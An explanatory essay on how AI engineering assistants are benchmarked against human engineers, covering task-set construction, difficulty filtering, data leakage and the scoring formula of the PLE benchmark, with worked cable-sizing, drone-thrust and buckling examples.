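# Evaluating AI Engineering Assistants Against Human Engineers: Task Sets, Human Baselines and the Meaning of Comparative Scores

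## What is compared when an AI assistant is tested against engineers

An engineering assistant is an AI system that does part of the work of designing physical things. It might size cables and beams, draw machine parts, lay out circuit boards or write the calculations for a building. Developers and researchers test these assistants on professional tasks and compare the results with the work of human engineers. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. The result is often a single percentage, which people tend to read as a measure of how close the assistant comes to an engineer. Whether that reading is justified depends on what the testers compared.

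The assistants are changing fast. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, describes models that help engineers design, simulate and build physical products. Gallagher (2026), who has a background as an architect, tested thirteen models in *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*. In spring 2026 the strongest models still drew crudely. By October the best could produce drawing sets good enough for a building permit, but only for simple buildings and with skilled guidance.

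### From the brief to a checked design

*Physical-Engineering's Last Exam* (PLE), a benchmark from Google (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), gave AI systems 85 assignments. One is to plan the low-voltage power supply of a building with switchboards, overhead cable trays and 32 circuits, and to choose a cable for each circuit. Some circuits are feeders, which bring power to a switchboard, and the rest are branch circuits, which bring it to the equipment.

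Each cable must carry its current without overheating (engineers call the highest safe current its ampacity) and without losing too much voltage. Suppose a three-phase feeder carries 100 amperes over 80 metres at 400 volts. A copper conductor with a cross-section of 25 square millimetres has a resistance of roughly 0.93 ohms per kilometre when hot. Ignoring some smaller effects, it loses √3 × 100 × 0.08 × 0.93, or about 12.9 volts, which is 3.2% of the supply voltage. If the limit is 3%, this cable is too small, even though it can carry 100 amperes safely when it has room to cool. The next standard size, 35 square millimetres, loses about 2.3% and meets the limit, but it costs more. The choices also affect one another, because cables close together on a tray warm each other, so each can carry less current.

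The brief is the written request that starts the work. An engineer who proposes such a task for PLE fills in six fields: the situation, the inputs, the goal, the constraints, the method of verification and the expected output. The brief comes with project files, including drawings, equipment schedules, design codes and correspondence, some of which are out of date or irrelevant. The brief names the governing documents, but the solver has to find the clauses that apply.

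The solver in such a test is a language model together with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, runs its steps and collects its output. The harness can affect the score considerably. Google's model Gemini 4 Argon scored 43.2% on PLE in one harness and 31.1% in another, with the same tasks and marking. The spread was much smaller for most of the models that Han and colleagues tested, but a score published under the model's name alone still leaves out part of what produced it.

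The deliverable is what the solver hands in. For the cable assignment, this would be a schedule, a table that gives the chosen cable for every circuit. The deliverable then goes to the grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model. A program can check the schedule against hard constraints, the safety and feasibility requirements a design must meet to be usable. It can also compute an objective score, which measures how good a usable design is, for example by how close its cost is to the lowest possible. For a memo or a review letter, the grader is more likely to be a judge model, a language model that marks the document against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria).

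Finally the testers fold many results into one number, a composite score. In PLE this is the mean over all 85 tasks, and the best combination of model and harness reached 50.6%. (Some benchmarks report a pass rate instead, the share of attempts that meet every required threshold.)

Comparing the assistant's score of 50.6% with engineers' performance requires a human baseline, a measured result of people on the same tasks, and Han and colleagues report none. The score therefore does not show that the assistant does about half of an engineer's job. Practising engineers wrote or reviewed the tasks, and reference solutions (worked answers) help to build or check the grading, but a reference solution does not necessarily show how people perform under test conditions. An engineer working from the same files might score 90%, or 60%. On tasks where credit depends on coming close to a theoretical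 minimum cost, competent engineers might well fall far short of full marks, since clients seldom pay for that degree of refinement.

### Why engineering work is hard to mark

Most design problems cannot have an answer key like that of a multiple-choice exam. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of a controller that regulates the temperature of a stirred tank. Infinitely many controllers meet the requirements, so there is no single correct one to compare a proposal with. The paper's benchmark runs each proposed design through a simulation and checks how it behaves. Each task includes a reference design, but only to prove that the requirements can be met.

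However, acceptable designs are not equally good. Han and colleagues point out that two cable schedules can both comply fully with the code, yet one may cost more than 20% more to install. A checklist gives both the same mark. Including cost in the marking fixes this, but it also requires the tester to assume what the client wants. An engineer who expects the building to grow may choose larger cables than the present load needs. A grader that measures only compliance and cost will penalize the larger cables as waste, unless the brief mentioned future growth.

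Briefs often leave out necessary information. In Conffab's *Your AI Can't Engineer (Yet)*, a recorded talk from June 2026, Theodoros Galanos of the engineering consultancy Aurecon demonstrated this with a clearance calculation that required the width of a street and a walking speed. He withheld the walking speed, and in three attempts the model confidently gave three different answers. A careful engineer would ask for the missing figure or clearly state an assumption. In many tests there is nobody to ask, so the tester has to decide in advance whether a clearly stated assumption earns credit. That decision can change scores even when the quality of the engineering stays the same.

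Legal codes add another difficulty, because the right answer depends on where the building is. Another of Galanos's tasks asks whether the power supply on a fire-alarm circuit can feed all the devices on it. The task consists of inputs, a prescribed method of calculation, a required format for the answer and a program that checks it. If the files contain one country's standard and the checking program follows another's, a correct calculation scores zero. In the Conffab talk, Galanos admits that he found bugs in the checking programs after the fact, and argues that a low score should lead people to examine the whole set-up before they blame the model. That seems right to us only if high scores are examined in the same way, because it is just as easy to write a checker that accepts wrong answers.

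In real engineering work, a licensed engineer does the final review of a design, signs it and takes responsibility for it. A program can do only part of that review. In another PLE task, the solver receives a 3D model of an equipment hall with 128 cabinets and has to route cable trays, power lines, chilled-water pipes and sprinklers through the ceiling space. A program can detect every collision between a pipe and a column and measure the length of every route, but it checks only what its writers thought to include. A reviewer may notice a problem that nobody listed, such as a valve that no one can reach. Han and colleagues describe deliverables that a licensed reviewer could sign off, but programs and a judge model did the scoring, so a high PLE score does not mean that a licensed engineer has approved the design.

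### Analysis and synthesis

The cable example contains two kinds of work. Calculating the voltage drop of a given cable is analysis, in which the engineer predicts how a known design will behave. Finding a low-cost set of cables that meets all the limits is synthesis, in which the engineer looks for a design that meets known requirements. An analysis problem normally has one answer, while a synthesis problem usually has more than one. With ten standard sizes available for each of 32 circuits, there are 10³² possible schedules, so an engineer can check any one of them quickly but cannot check them all.

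This asymmetry lets testers use analysis to mark synthesis, as the tank simulation does. It also makes a good result on analysis weak evidence of skill at synthesis, since an assistant may compute every voltage drop correctly and still propose a poor schedule.

Neema, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence*, build an evaluation scheme around this distinction. They classify engineering problems along three dimensions. The first is the direction of reasoning, which is forward for analysis and inverse for synthesis. The second is whether a problem concerns only a design's static features, such as its structure, or also its behaviour over time. The third is scope. In a closed problem the choices are bounded, as when an engineer completes a template, while in an open one the engineer must also work out which choices and performance measures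 matter.

They adapted six levels along these dimensions from Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 classification of educational goals. Their examples concern the motors and propellers of electric drones.

| Level | Example | Direction | Behaviour | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remember | State the equation for a propeller's thrust in still air | Forward | Not applicable | Closed |
| 2. Understand | Identify the propeller's diameter and pitch in a given design | Forward | Static | Closed |
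| 3. Apply | Compute the change in thrust when the diameter grows from 18 to 20 inches at constant speed | Forward | Static and dynamic | Closed |
| 4. Analyse | Explain why a 12 kg drone may lack thrust at 7,500 revolutions per minute | Forward, partly inverse | Static and dynamic | Closed |
| 5. Create | Choose motors and propellers for a 14 kg drone that must hover for 12 minutes | Forward and inverse | Static and dynamic | Partly open |
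| 6. Reflect | Find the assumptions behind a drone's poor climb at high altitude | Both directions | Static and dynamic | Open |

The lower levels are easy to check by hand. Thrust is *T = C·ρ·n²·D⁴*, where *C* is a coefficient that depends on the propeller, *ρ* is air density, *n* is rotation speed and *D* is the propeller's diameter. Increasing the diameter from 18 to 20 inches therefore multiplies thrust by (20/18)⁴, a gain of about 52%, which is the expected answer at level 3. At level 4, a 12 kg drone with four motors needs 29.4 newtons of thrust from each, but each delivers only 26.4 at 7,500 revolutions per minute. Since thrust grows with the square of rotation speed, the motors would have to turn at about 7,900 revolutions per minute.

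The model answer at level 5 is less reliable. The brief requires a hover of at least 12 minutes, and the answer lists a hover time of 12 to 14 minutes from a 12 ampere-hour battery, with each motor drawing 19 to 21 amperes. The listed thrust of 34.3 newtons per motor is exactly a quarter of the drone's weight, so the motors draw these currents while hovering. Together, the four motors draw 76 to 84 amperes and empty the battery in roughly nine minutes, which is less than the brief requires. A grader that calculated the hover time would therefore reject the reference solution, and one that rewarded resemblance to it would pass drones with the same fault.

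Neema and colleagues vary the marking method by level. Programs can score levels 1 to 3 almost entirely. At level 4 a simulation can confirm that a proposed repair works, and at level 5 programs can check constraints and compare the design with reference designs. Level 6 often needs human experts to mark it. In the level 6 drone example, the designer had relied on the manufacturer's performance data, which assume the dense air at sea level, and the assistant has to recognise this as the flaw in its own method.

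The levels are useful for describing a task set, the collection of tasks behind a benchmark's scores, but less useful as a scale of difficulty. The three dimensions rise more or less together from row to row, but they do not always do so in real tasks. Cable sizing is synthesis, which suggests level 5, but it is largely static and its choices come from a catalogue, which suggests a lower level. A higher level is also not necessarily harder for an AI system. The loss of thrust in thin air is textbook material, and a model trained on a lot of text might explain it more easily than it could produce 32 compatible cable sizes.

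Neema and colleagues also have a stake in the scheme, because they work at P-1 AI, which is building an assistant called Archie to automate tasks that engineers perform when they design physical systems. This is no reason to reject the levels, which anyone can inspect, but Neema and colleagues have yet to show that the levels separate strong engineers from weak ones. They chose the drone partly because it would allow a comparison of human engineers, general-purpose models and specialised models, but the paper contains no such comparison and no scores for people or models.

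### Which work, which people, which conditions

Anyone who claims that an AI assistant matches engineers should specify the work being compared. Computing a voltage drop, completing a cable schedule and deciding what a building will need in twenty years are all electrical engineering tasks, but success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

The claim also depends on which engineers the assistant is compared with. A recent graduate, a specialist in power distribution and a licensed engineer from another discipline would probably produce quite different schedules, and any of them could appear in a headline as "human engineers".

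The comparison also depends on the conditions under which each side worked. Gallagher's best drawings came from a model guided by an experienced person, not from a model working alone. In PLE, each run could last up to six hours, with no internet access or colleague to consult. Engineers might do worse under those rules than in their normal work, but letting them work as they normally do would change the test. Han and colleagues document the work and the assistants' conditions in detail, but no engineers sat the test, so their 50.6% figure compares assistants only with one another and with a marking scheme.

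## How engineering tasks are chosen and built

A score supports a claim about engineering work only if the tasks resemble that work, both in kind and in proportion. A task set is representative of a job when the result on the set is a fair estimate of the result on the whole job. Suppose a consultancy listed every task that its electrical engineers completed last year and drew 100 of them at random. If an assistant did 60 of the 100 acceptably, it could probably do between 50% and 70% of the tasks on the list. (That is a share of tasks, not of hours or of value, and it holds only for that firm.)

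Engineering benchmarks are not random samples of engineers' work, because client files are confidential, no complete list of tasks exists, and much of the work leaves nothing a grader could mark. Testers in other fields take shortcuts too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 27.0% relied on convenience sampling, which uses whatever items are at hand. Only 17.1% used random sampling or stratified sampling, in which the tester divides the possible tasks into groups and draws from each. Convenient items can be unrepresentative. People who write a mathematics exam for students without calculators choose numbers that are easy to handle, so the exam is a poor test of awkward arithmetic. Textbook beams, with round-number spans and simple loads, are a poor sample of real beams for the same reason.

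Four properties help describe how far a task set falls short of the ideal. Authenticity is how closely a task resembles paid engineering work, including the state of the files and the form of the deliverable. A task is complete if the brief and files contain everything a competent engineer needs to solve it. It is checkable if a grader can reliably tell acceptable work from unacceptable work. Coverage is the share of the relevant work that the whole set includes. A set of a hundred real cable schedules would be highly authentic but would not cover drainage design.

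### Four task sets

EngDesign, by Guo and colleagues, is a simulation-based benchmark in which the solver returns design parameters or code. More than 40 graduate students and researchers responded to a call for contributions, proposing 186 tasks drawn from open sources such as university course projects. A language model screened the briefs for missing information, and two rounds of human review, the second by faculty experts, left 101 tasks in nine domains. Control design and signal processing have 18 tasks each, while mechanical systems has seven. Guo and colleagues attribute the uneven spread to their contributors' expertise and the strictness of the review, so the tasks are a convenience sample.

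*Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) collects 47 optimisation tasks that each give the solver a working but unrefined design to improve. One task is to make a truss lighter without overstressing it, and another is to charge a battery faster without damaging it. A task qualified only if it had a self-contained brief, a program that scores any proposed design, and a starting design that already met every hard constraint. The solver's output is mostly code.

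Both sets include tasks well outside the engineering of physical things. EngDesign has tasks on operating systems, and Frontier-Eng has tasks on encryption speed and warehouse stocks. Han and colleagues count only 13 EngDesign tasks and three Frontier-Eng tasks as professional electrical, civil, structural or mechanical engineering. This count helps them argue for their own benchmark and is rather strict, since EngDesign lists 20 tasks under mechanical systems and structure design alone. Still, the number of fields in a benchmark's description is a poor guide to its coverage. The *Frontier-Eng* paper groups its 47 tasks into five categories, while the project page, Einsia AI's *Frontier-Engineering Bench* (2026), lists twelve domains for the same tasks.

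*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on professional software. Experts chose 26 programs, including AutoCAD, Revit and KiCad, and gathered typical uses of each from manuals, user forums and textbooks. This produced 1,301 tasks, which require the solver to submit files such as 3D models, circuit board designs and simulation results. AI tools standardised the wording and wrote the programs that check the submissions, and experts reviewed every task. The tasks reflect what the software can do, which is not necessarily what engineers most often do with it.

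To limit costs, Gao and colleagues scored models on only 306 of the tasks. They divided nearly all the tasks into 72 groups by program, type of task and mode of operation, and drew four or five at random from each. Although this sampling is stratified, it draws only on their own collection and gives a rarely used program about as much weight as one that an office opens every day. Weighting the six types of task equally would lower the score of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 from 44.7 to 38.9 out of 100.

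The following table compares these sets with PLE.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Origin | Writers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngDesign (2025) | 101 | Open sources, coursework, contributors' own knowledge | Graduate students and researchers | Design parameters or code |
| Frontier-Eng (April 2026) | 47 | Competitions, academic test suites, coursework, simulators, original tasks | Contributors including domain experts | Mostly code |
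| EngiWorld (October 2026) | 1,301, of which 306 used for scoring | Manuals, forums, textbooks | Domain experts, with AI help | Files from professional software |
| PLE (October 2026) | 85 | Requests and briefs from practising engineers | Engineers alone (44), engineers and an AI pipeline (41) | Reports, schedules, drawings, 3D models |

### When one property costs another

A self-contained brief keeps solvers from failing because a figure was missing. But it can also make the task less realistic by removing the need to find out which document governs, which is a large part of an engineer's work. PLE restores some of that work by scattering the information among many files, so somebody has to verify that the files determine an answer.

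It is harder to make a task both checkable and authentic. Gao and colleagues built two versions of each of ten design problems. In one problem, the solver designs a plastic mount for a circuit board with two heaters. The version with a prescribed workflow requires the solver to extract the board's dimensions in one program, model the enclosure in a second, assemble the parts in a third, render a picture in a fourth, and submit 18 files. In the free version, the solver may use any software and submits a single 3D assembly. Seven models attempted both versions of four problems. All 28 runs with the prescribed workflow failed, while 13 of the 28 free runs passed.

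The prescribed workflow is closer to practice in an office where colleagues depend on one another's files. The extra files give the checking program more to inspect, but also more grounds for rejecting a sound design. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash passed the free version of the mount but failed the prescribed version because its log of the programs it had used was 478 bytes long, below the 500-byte minimum. In another task, a solver had to pull on the end of a part with a force of about 1,000 newtons. It entered the load as a pressure of 11.111 newtons per square millimetre on a 30 by 3 millimetre face, which gives the same force, but failed because the task required the load to be entered as a force or a displacement.

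Other failures were more realistic. One solver used the wrong column name in a table of board dimensions, so the checking program could not read the size of a hole. A colleague's software might well have failed to read it too. The result of 0 out of 28 therefore mixes design errors, careless handovers and formalities, and four problems are too few to separate them.

The need for checkable results also limits which fields benchmarks cover. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to match the tasks of 43 benchmarks to a US government catalogue of occupations. They estimate that about 71% of the work in architecture and engineering is digital, yet only 0.7% of the benchmark examples come from that field. Computing and mathematics dominate the examples, though they account for 7.6% of US employment. Wang and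 colleagues suggest that testers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results easy to verify. EngiWorld and PLE came out after this survey, so engineering's share has probably grown.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* is more recent and covers 29 benchmarks. It counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks matches five or more benchmark prompts, and 19 of 56 architecture and engineering occupations meet that standard. The standard is generous, because an occupation can meet it with nearly all of its tasks untested. However, Mercor left out benchmarks that current models have almost solved, and acknowledges that this may understate coverage of easier work. The company also supplies experts to benchmark developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps.

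### How Han and colleagues built PLE

Practising engineers recruited by Mercor wrote 44 of PLE's 85 tasks from start to finish. Each engineer drafted a request that a colleague or client might send, built a project folder around it and wrote the rubric. In one task, a manager wants part of a cost estimate checked against the drawings before it goes to a surety broker, who arranges a financial guarantee for construction work. The solver has to compare a spreadsheet with three drainage sheets and a hydraulic report, correct the quantities and prices, and write a memo for the manager's signature.

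The folders contain 63 files on average. The engineers wrote the files from scratch, which avoids confidential material but means the projects are fictional. The 44 tasks share only 12 folders, so a model that misreads one project may fail several tasks, and the set is less varied than one with 44 separate projects would be.

The other 41 tasks came from a pipeline in which AI agents did most of the building:

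1. A practising engineer writes a brief in the six fields described earlier.
2. A creator agent, which is Claude Opus 5 in the harness Claude Code, looks for public or licensed documents such as standards, drawing sets and manufacturers' data, and assembles a project folder. The folder must contain at least three file formats.
3. The creator writes the instruction, the grading program and a reference solution.
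4. A solver agent, also Claude Opus 5 but in a different harness, typically makes three attempts without access to the internet, the grader or the reference solution.
5. If the average score of these attempts is above a set bar, the creator reads the solver's logs and works out what made the task easy. It then changes the objective, adds constraints or looks for richer documents, and the solver tries again.
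6. Once the average is below the bar, and a separate audit has confirmed the reference answer, an engineer from Mercor reviews the whole task and makes it harder still if possible.

Han and colleagues told the creator that difficulty must come from the material, never from vague instructions or hidden traps. The resulting tasks are larger than the expert-authored ones and require 4.9 files on average, compared with 1.1.

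Engineers received an average of $4,663 for each expert-authored task and $3,157 for validating and hardening each co-authored one, so the pipeline reduced expert fees per task by only about a third. The fees total roughly $335,000. At the higher rate, a set as large as EngiWorld would cost about $6 million, which helps explain why the more authentic sets are small. PLE has only ten structural tasks, all from the pipeline.

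### What filtering by difficulty does

The loop between creator and solver is a form of difficulty filtering. In a simpler form, the tester discards the tasks a solver can already do. Suppose 100 candidate tasks fairly represent a job, a solver can do 70 of them, and the tester keeps the other 30. If the solver's results never varied, it would score 0% on the finished benchmark even though it could do 70% of the job. A much weaker solver that could do only 10 of the 100 tasks would also score 0% on the 90 tasks left after the same procedure, so the score doesn't show what share of the job either solver can do.

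Results vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose the solver always succeeds on 60 tasks, never succeeds on 20, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 20. It still solves 70 on average. The tester then keeps the 20 tasks it never solves and about ten others that it happened to fail. On a fresh attempt, the solver completes about five of those ten, for a score of 17%. Another model that can also solve 70 of the original 100, but whose failures are unrelated to the solver's, would complete about 21 of the same 30 tasks and score 70%. Real models tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so the gap would normally be smaller, but filtering can still give two equally useful models different scores.

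Han and colleagues redesign easy tasks that a simpler filter would discard. This keeps the engineer's brief, but the finished set still does not reflect how often each level of difficulty occurs at work. For example, a cable schedule with five extra constraints may be realistic but rare. The size of the effect in PLE is unclear because the paper gives neither the filter's threshold nor the solver's scores on first drafts. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, scored 53.1% on the expert-authored tasks and 48.0% on the co-authored ones in its best harness. That gap is small, and the filter may explain only part of it because the two groups also differ in content and marking.

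Filtering also increases the share of faulty tasks. If five of the 100 candidate tasks have a faulty grading program that rejects every answer, the solver fails all five, so the filter keeps them. Their share rises from 5% of the candidates to 17% of the 30 remaining tasks. PLE's audit and expert review are meant to catch such tasks.

Evidence from language tests suggests that these worries are justified. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined how filtering four tests of language understanding and common sense affected the results of 18 models. The filter removed questions that simple classifiers usually answered correctly from one model's internal representation of the text. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above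 45%, which was only slightly better than guessing. The scores were then so close together that a few questions could change a model's rank, and the order of the models also shifted with the choice of filtering model. Human annotators had disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining questions.

Phang and colleagues found the largest losses when the model under test shared its base with the model used for filtering. PLE has a similar overlap, because Claude Opus 5 was the solver and also ranks fifth. This probably puts it at some disadvantage, since nearly half the tasks were finalized only after it had done badly on them. But Claude Opus 5 was also the creator, and may follow its own instructions and conventions more easily. The engineers' later changes would weaken both effects.

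If Claude Opus 5's score dropped much more than other models' scores between the expert-authored and the co-authored tasks, the filter would be the likely cause, but Han and colleagues publish that split only for Claude Opus 5.5. Even a small penalty would matter, because Claude Opus 5 is 0.6 points behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon overall, and a loss of about 1.2 points on the co-authored tasks would explain that gap.

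There is still a good reason to filter tasks. When every strong model does 95 of 100 tasks, the benchmark can no longer show whether a new model is better, and the testers spend most of their money on runs whose results they could have predicted. Tasks that are too hard are just as uninformative. In EngiWorld, all seven models solved the same 30 of the 306 tasks and scored zero on another 129, so only the remaining 147 help to compare them. A filter that kept tasks of middling difficulty would use the same budget better.

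Frontier-Eng also leaves room for progress, but does so by rewarding every improvement in a design, so a model can keep gaining after it has met the basic requirements. Han and colleagues call the benchmark close to saturation because the best agent beats the starting design on 97.9% of the tasks. That seems too harsh to us, because the starting designs are often deliberately naive. For example, one charges a battery at a constant current. An agent can beat such a design and still have much left to gain.

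A tester who wants both room for progress and an estimate of how much of the job a model can do can keep a record of the discarded tasks. In the example with 100 candidates, suppose a later model does 12 of the 30 hard tasks, for a score of 40%. If spot checks show that it can still do the 70 easy ones, it can do about 82% of the job. Without the record, the tester can report only the 40%, and readers will be tempted to treat that as the model's share of the job.

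### Leakage

A task can lose much of its value once it is public. Developers train models on text from the web, and a model that has seen a task with its solution may reproduce the answer from memory. Checking answers by simulation does not solve this problem, because a recalled truss design carries its loads as well as a new one. EngDesign, Frontier-Eng and EngiWorld all took material from courses, competitions, textbooks or forums, so solutions to some tasks may have been in the training data before the benchmarks existed.

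Han and colleagues plan to publish 29 of PLE's tasks with their graders and keep the other 56 private for an open competition. This reduces the risk but cannot remove it, because testing a commercial model means sending the task files to the company that runs it, and secrecy then depends on what that company does with them. Outsiders also cannot inspect the private tasks for errors and have to trust Google, whose own models are in the ranking.

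Dividing the tasks into public and private sets lets evaluators check for leakage later. Suppose older models score 45% on both sets, and a model trained after publication scores 65% on the public tasks and 50% on the private ones. The 15-point gap would be a warning sign. A gap of a few points would be weak evidence, because there are only 29 public tasks.

### Work outside the task sets

All four sets leave out engineering work that involves dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues found that such work is largely absent from benchmarks, which concentrate on getting information and working with computers. PLE's folders include e-mails and meeting minutes, but these record past conversations. The solver cannot persuade an architect to give up ceiling space or ask a contractor which of two layouts would be easier to build.

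An AI assistant working on a benchmark task cannot visit the site and has only the files in the task folder. An engineer who surveys an old building may find a pipe that the drawings omit and have to change the design. If Wang and colleagues are right that 71% of architecture and engineering work is digital, even a perfect score on a task set that represented all of that digital work would leave the other 29% untested.

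The tasks also leave out how a project changes over time. The best configuration in PLE spent an average of 63 minutes on a task, whereas a building project can take years. During those years the client may add a floor or a manufacturer may withdraw a product, and the engineer has to work with decisions made before anyone knew about these changes. PLE includes outdated drawings that reflect such changes, but the changes are complete before the solver starts.

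Testers could include some of this by changing the client's requirements halfway through a run. For example, they could move a switchboard after the solver has sized the cables, then check whether every affected document reflects the new position. Negotiation would be harder to add, because it needs either people or a convincing simulation of them, and two competent engineers might reasonably settle for different terms.

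## How a design is turned into a score

A design's score depends on how testers mark it. Suppose a cable schedule meets 29 of 30 requirements but fails the one that no cable may overheat. It scores 97% on a checklist that counts every requirement equally, 39% under PLE's formula for design tasks, and 0% on a test that rejects every unsafe design. A client would probably agree with the 0%, because nobody can install the schedule as it stands, but a developer would learn more from the 97% about how close the assistant came.

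### Four ways of marking

A simulation predicts how a design will behave, and the grader compares the prediction with the requirements. A physical test measures a real object instead, usually at much greater cost. To mark a controller in EngDesign, for example, Guo and colleagues extract the model's proposed settings and run them in engineering software, which measures how quickly the system settles, how far it overshoots its target and how close it comes to instability. The program then returns a pass or fail and a mark out of 100. A stable controller that meets only some of the performance requirements might earn 20 points.

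A simulation detects only the failures it models. For example, a solid steel rod 20 millimetres thick and 2 metres long might have to carry a compressive load of 20 kilonewtons between hinged ends. The stress is about 64 newtons per square millimetre, a quarter of what ordinary structural steel can bear, so a simulation that checks only stress passes the rod. But slender rods buckle sideways long before the steel gives way. Euler's formula for the buckling load is π²*EI*/*L*², where *E* is the stiffness of the steel, *I* depends on the shape of the cross-section and *L* is the length. The buckling load for this rod is about 3.9 kilonewtons, so it would fail at about a fifth of its intended load.

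Simulated results also vary for reasons unrelated to the design. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), an AI agent limited to 15 simulations changed about 1,650 values in the computer model of a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open. It lowered the strain measure by a third, roughly ten times the variation from rebuilding the model alone. Without that comparison, a tester could mistake noise for a small improvement. Low strain alone would not show that anyone could manufacture the stent.

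A weighted rubric gives each criterion a number of points, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. In the PLE task about a cost estimate for a surety broker, stating the correct subtotal of $1,303,717.70 earns 10 points, while presentation items earn 1 each. Rubrics suit memos and reports, which no simulation can test. But they can give a high score to a document with a fatal error. If a rubric had one 10-point item for the subtotal and 30 one-point items, a memo that got only the subtotal wrong would score 75%, even though the manager could not send it.

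Rubrics can also penalize one mistake several times. The same brief asks for a table of corrections, a subtotal and a revised bond figure. An engineer who misreads one quantity gets a line of the table, the subtotal and perhaps the bond figure wrong, although a reviewer would see a single slip that takes a minute to correct.

An all-or-nothing gate gives no credit unless the design meets every hard constraint. PLE uses one for its ceiling layouts, which score 0% if a pipe runs through a solid object or a row of cabinets has no supply. A layout in which one pipe overlaps a cable tray by a few millimetres therefore scores the same as an empty ceiling, even if an installer could easily shift the pipe on site. Across all models and harnesses, such gates produced 726 zeros on only four tasks (two ceiling layouts and two site designs), about 70% of the runs on those tasks. The scores don't show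 which of these designs came close to passing.

An objective score ranks usable designs by a quantity such as cost, weight or energy use. *Frontier-Eng*, for example, scores the best usable design that an agent finds within a fixed budget. This kind of score doesn't reflect merits that the chosen quantity leaves out. The cheapest compliant schedule for 32 circuits might use nine cable sizes, while an experienced engineer might use four to simplify ordering and reduce mistakes on site. If the cost formula includes only cable prices and standard labour rates, the engineer's schedule scores lower.

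### PLE's formula for design tasks

Han and colleagues use rubrics alone for the 44 expert-authored tasks. For 37 of the 41 co-authored tasks, which an AI pipeline built from engineers' briefs, they combine three of these methods in one formula. (The other four are the ceiling layouts and site designs.)

The formula starts with *p*, the share of constraints that a design meets. A task has about 30 constraints on average. Some are hard, and the rest are soft and concern documentation and conventions. Since *p* cannot tell a cheap compliant design from an expensive one, the formula needs a measure of cost as well. For a task that asks for the cheapest compliant design, this is

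*O* = *c*_bound / *c*

where *c* is the cost of the design and *c*_bound is a lower bound, a cost that no compliant design can beat. A design that costs 120 when the bound is 100 has an *O* of 0.83.

On its own, *O* would reward dangerous designs. A schedule full of undersized cables might cost 80, less than any compliant design. The formula therefore includes a gate, *G*, which is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise.

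*O* is also generous to lazy designs. Suppose a compliant schedule that nobody tried to optimise costs 150. It still has an *O* of 0.67. Han and colleagues correct for this by measuring the improvement over such a naive design:

*O′* = (*O* − *O*_naive) / (1 − *O*_naive)

Here *O*_naive is the value of *O* for the naive design. The formula replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1, so a naive design earns nothing and a design at the bound earns full marks. The score is then

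*s* = 0.4*p* + 0.6*GO′*

and a task's score is the average of *s* over the items in its deliverable. The following table applies the formula to four designs, with a bound of 100 and a naive cost of 150.

| Design | *p* | *G* | *O′* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets 29 of 30 constraints, fails a hard one | 0.967 | 0 | No effect | 0.39 |
| Meets 26 of 30, including all hard ones, costs 120 | 0.867 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
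| Meets all 30, costs 150 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Meets 26 of 30, including all hard ones, costs 150 | 0.867 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |

In the second row, *O* is 100/120, or 0.833, and *O*_naive is 100/150, or 0.667. *O′* is therefore 0.167/0.333, or 0.50, and the score is 0.4 × 0.867 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.65.

The first and last rows are harder to defend. A design that is unsafe or impossible to build scores 0.39, while a usable one with four documentation faults scores 0.35. Even a flawless but unoptimised design scores only about 0.01 more than the unusable one. This happens because *G* multiplies only the cost term, so an unusable design keeps its credit for all the other constraints. Applying the gate to the whole formula would fix this, but every unusable design would then score zero, and the tester could no longer see which ones came close.

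The score also depends heavily on the choice of naive design, even when the client would pay the same price for the same cables. A fully compliant design that costs 120 against a bound of 100 scores 0.70 if the naive design costs 150, 0.80 if it costs 200, and 0.40 if it costs 110. On tasks with no naive design, *O*_naive is 0 and the same design scores 0.90.

A score of 50% therefore does not correspond to a fixed amount of completed work, such as half of what an engineer would do. With the bound and naive cost in the table, a fully compliant design that costs about 138 scores 0.50. A client could build it immediately and might regard the price as normal. A deliverable with two items can also average 0.50 if one scores 0.36 and the other 0.64. The first fails a hard constraint and meets 90% of the constraints overall, so it needs more design work, while the second is fully compliant and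 costs 125. An overall PLE score also includes rubric marks, which measure something else.

### Many constraints met, few usable designs

The top configuration, Claude Opus 5.5 in the Claude Code harness, met 91% of the constraints on an average deliverable item in the co-authored tasks, but only 41.3% of its items met every hard constraint. Both figures can be true because missing a single hard constraint is enough to fail an item. If an item had nine hard constraints and the assistant had a 91% chance of meeting each one independently, it would have a 0.91⁹, or 43%, chance of meeting all nine. Real failures tend to cluster, since one misread drawing can break several constraints, so the items may well have more than nine hard constraints each.

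The same arithmetic applies to human engineers. An engineer who had a 99% chance of meeting each of 30 constraints would miss at least one in about 26% of designs. This is one reason engineers have colleagues check their work.

PLE's formula gives considerable credit to items that failed. Even if every usable item met all of its constraints, those items would account for only 41.3 of the 91 percentage points. The unusable items must supply the other 49.7, which at a weight of 0.4 adds about 20 points to the average item score. The configuration averages 48.0% over all co-authored tasks, so around two-fifths of its score seems to come from designs that nobody could use as delivered. This comparison is rough because the 48.0% average counts tasks rather than items and includes the four tasks with other graders.

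Nearly correct designs may still have some value. Replacing one undersized cable takes minutes once somebody has found it. The grading program can list the failed constraints, but in ordinary work there is no such list, so a reviewer may have to check all 32 circuits to find the bad one. The time saved depends largely on how long that search takes.

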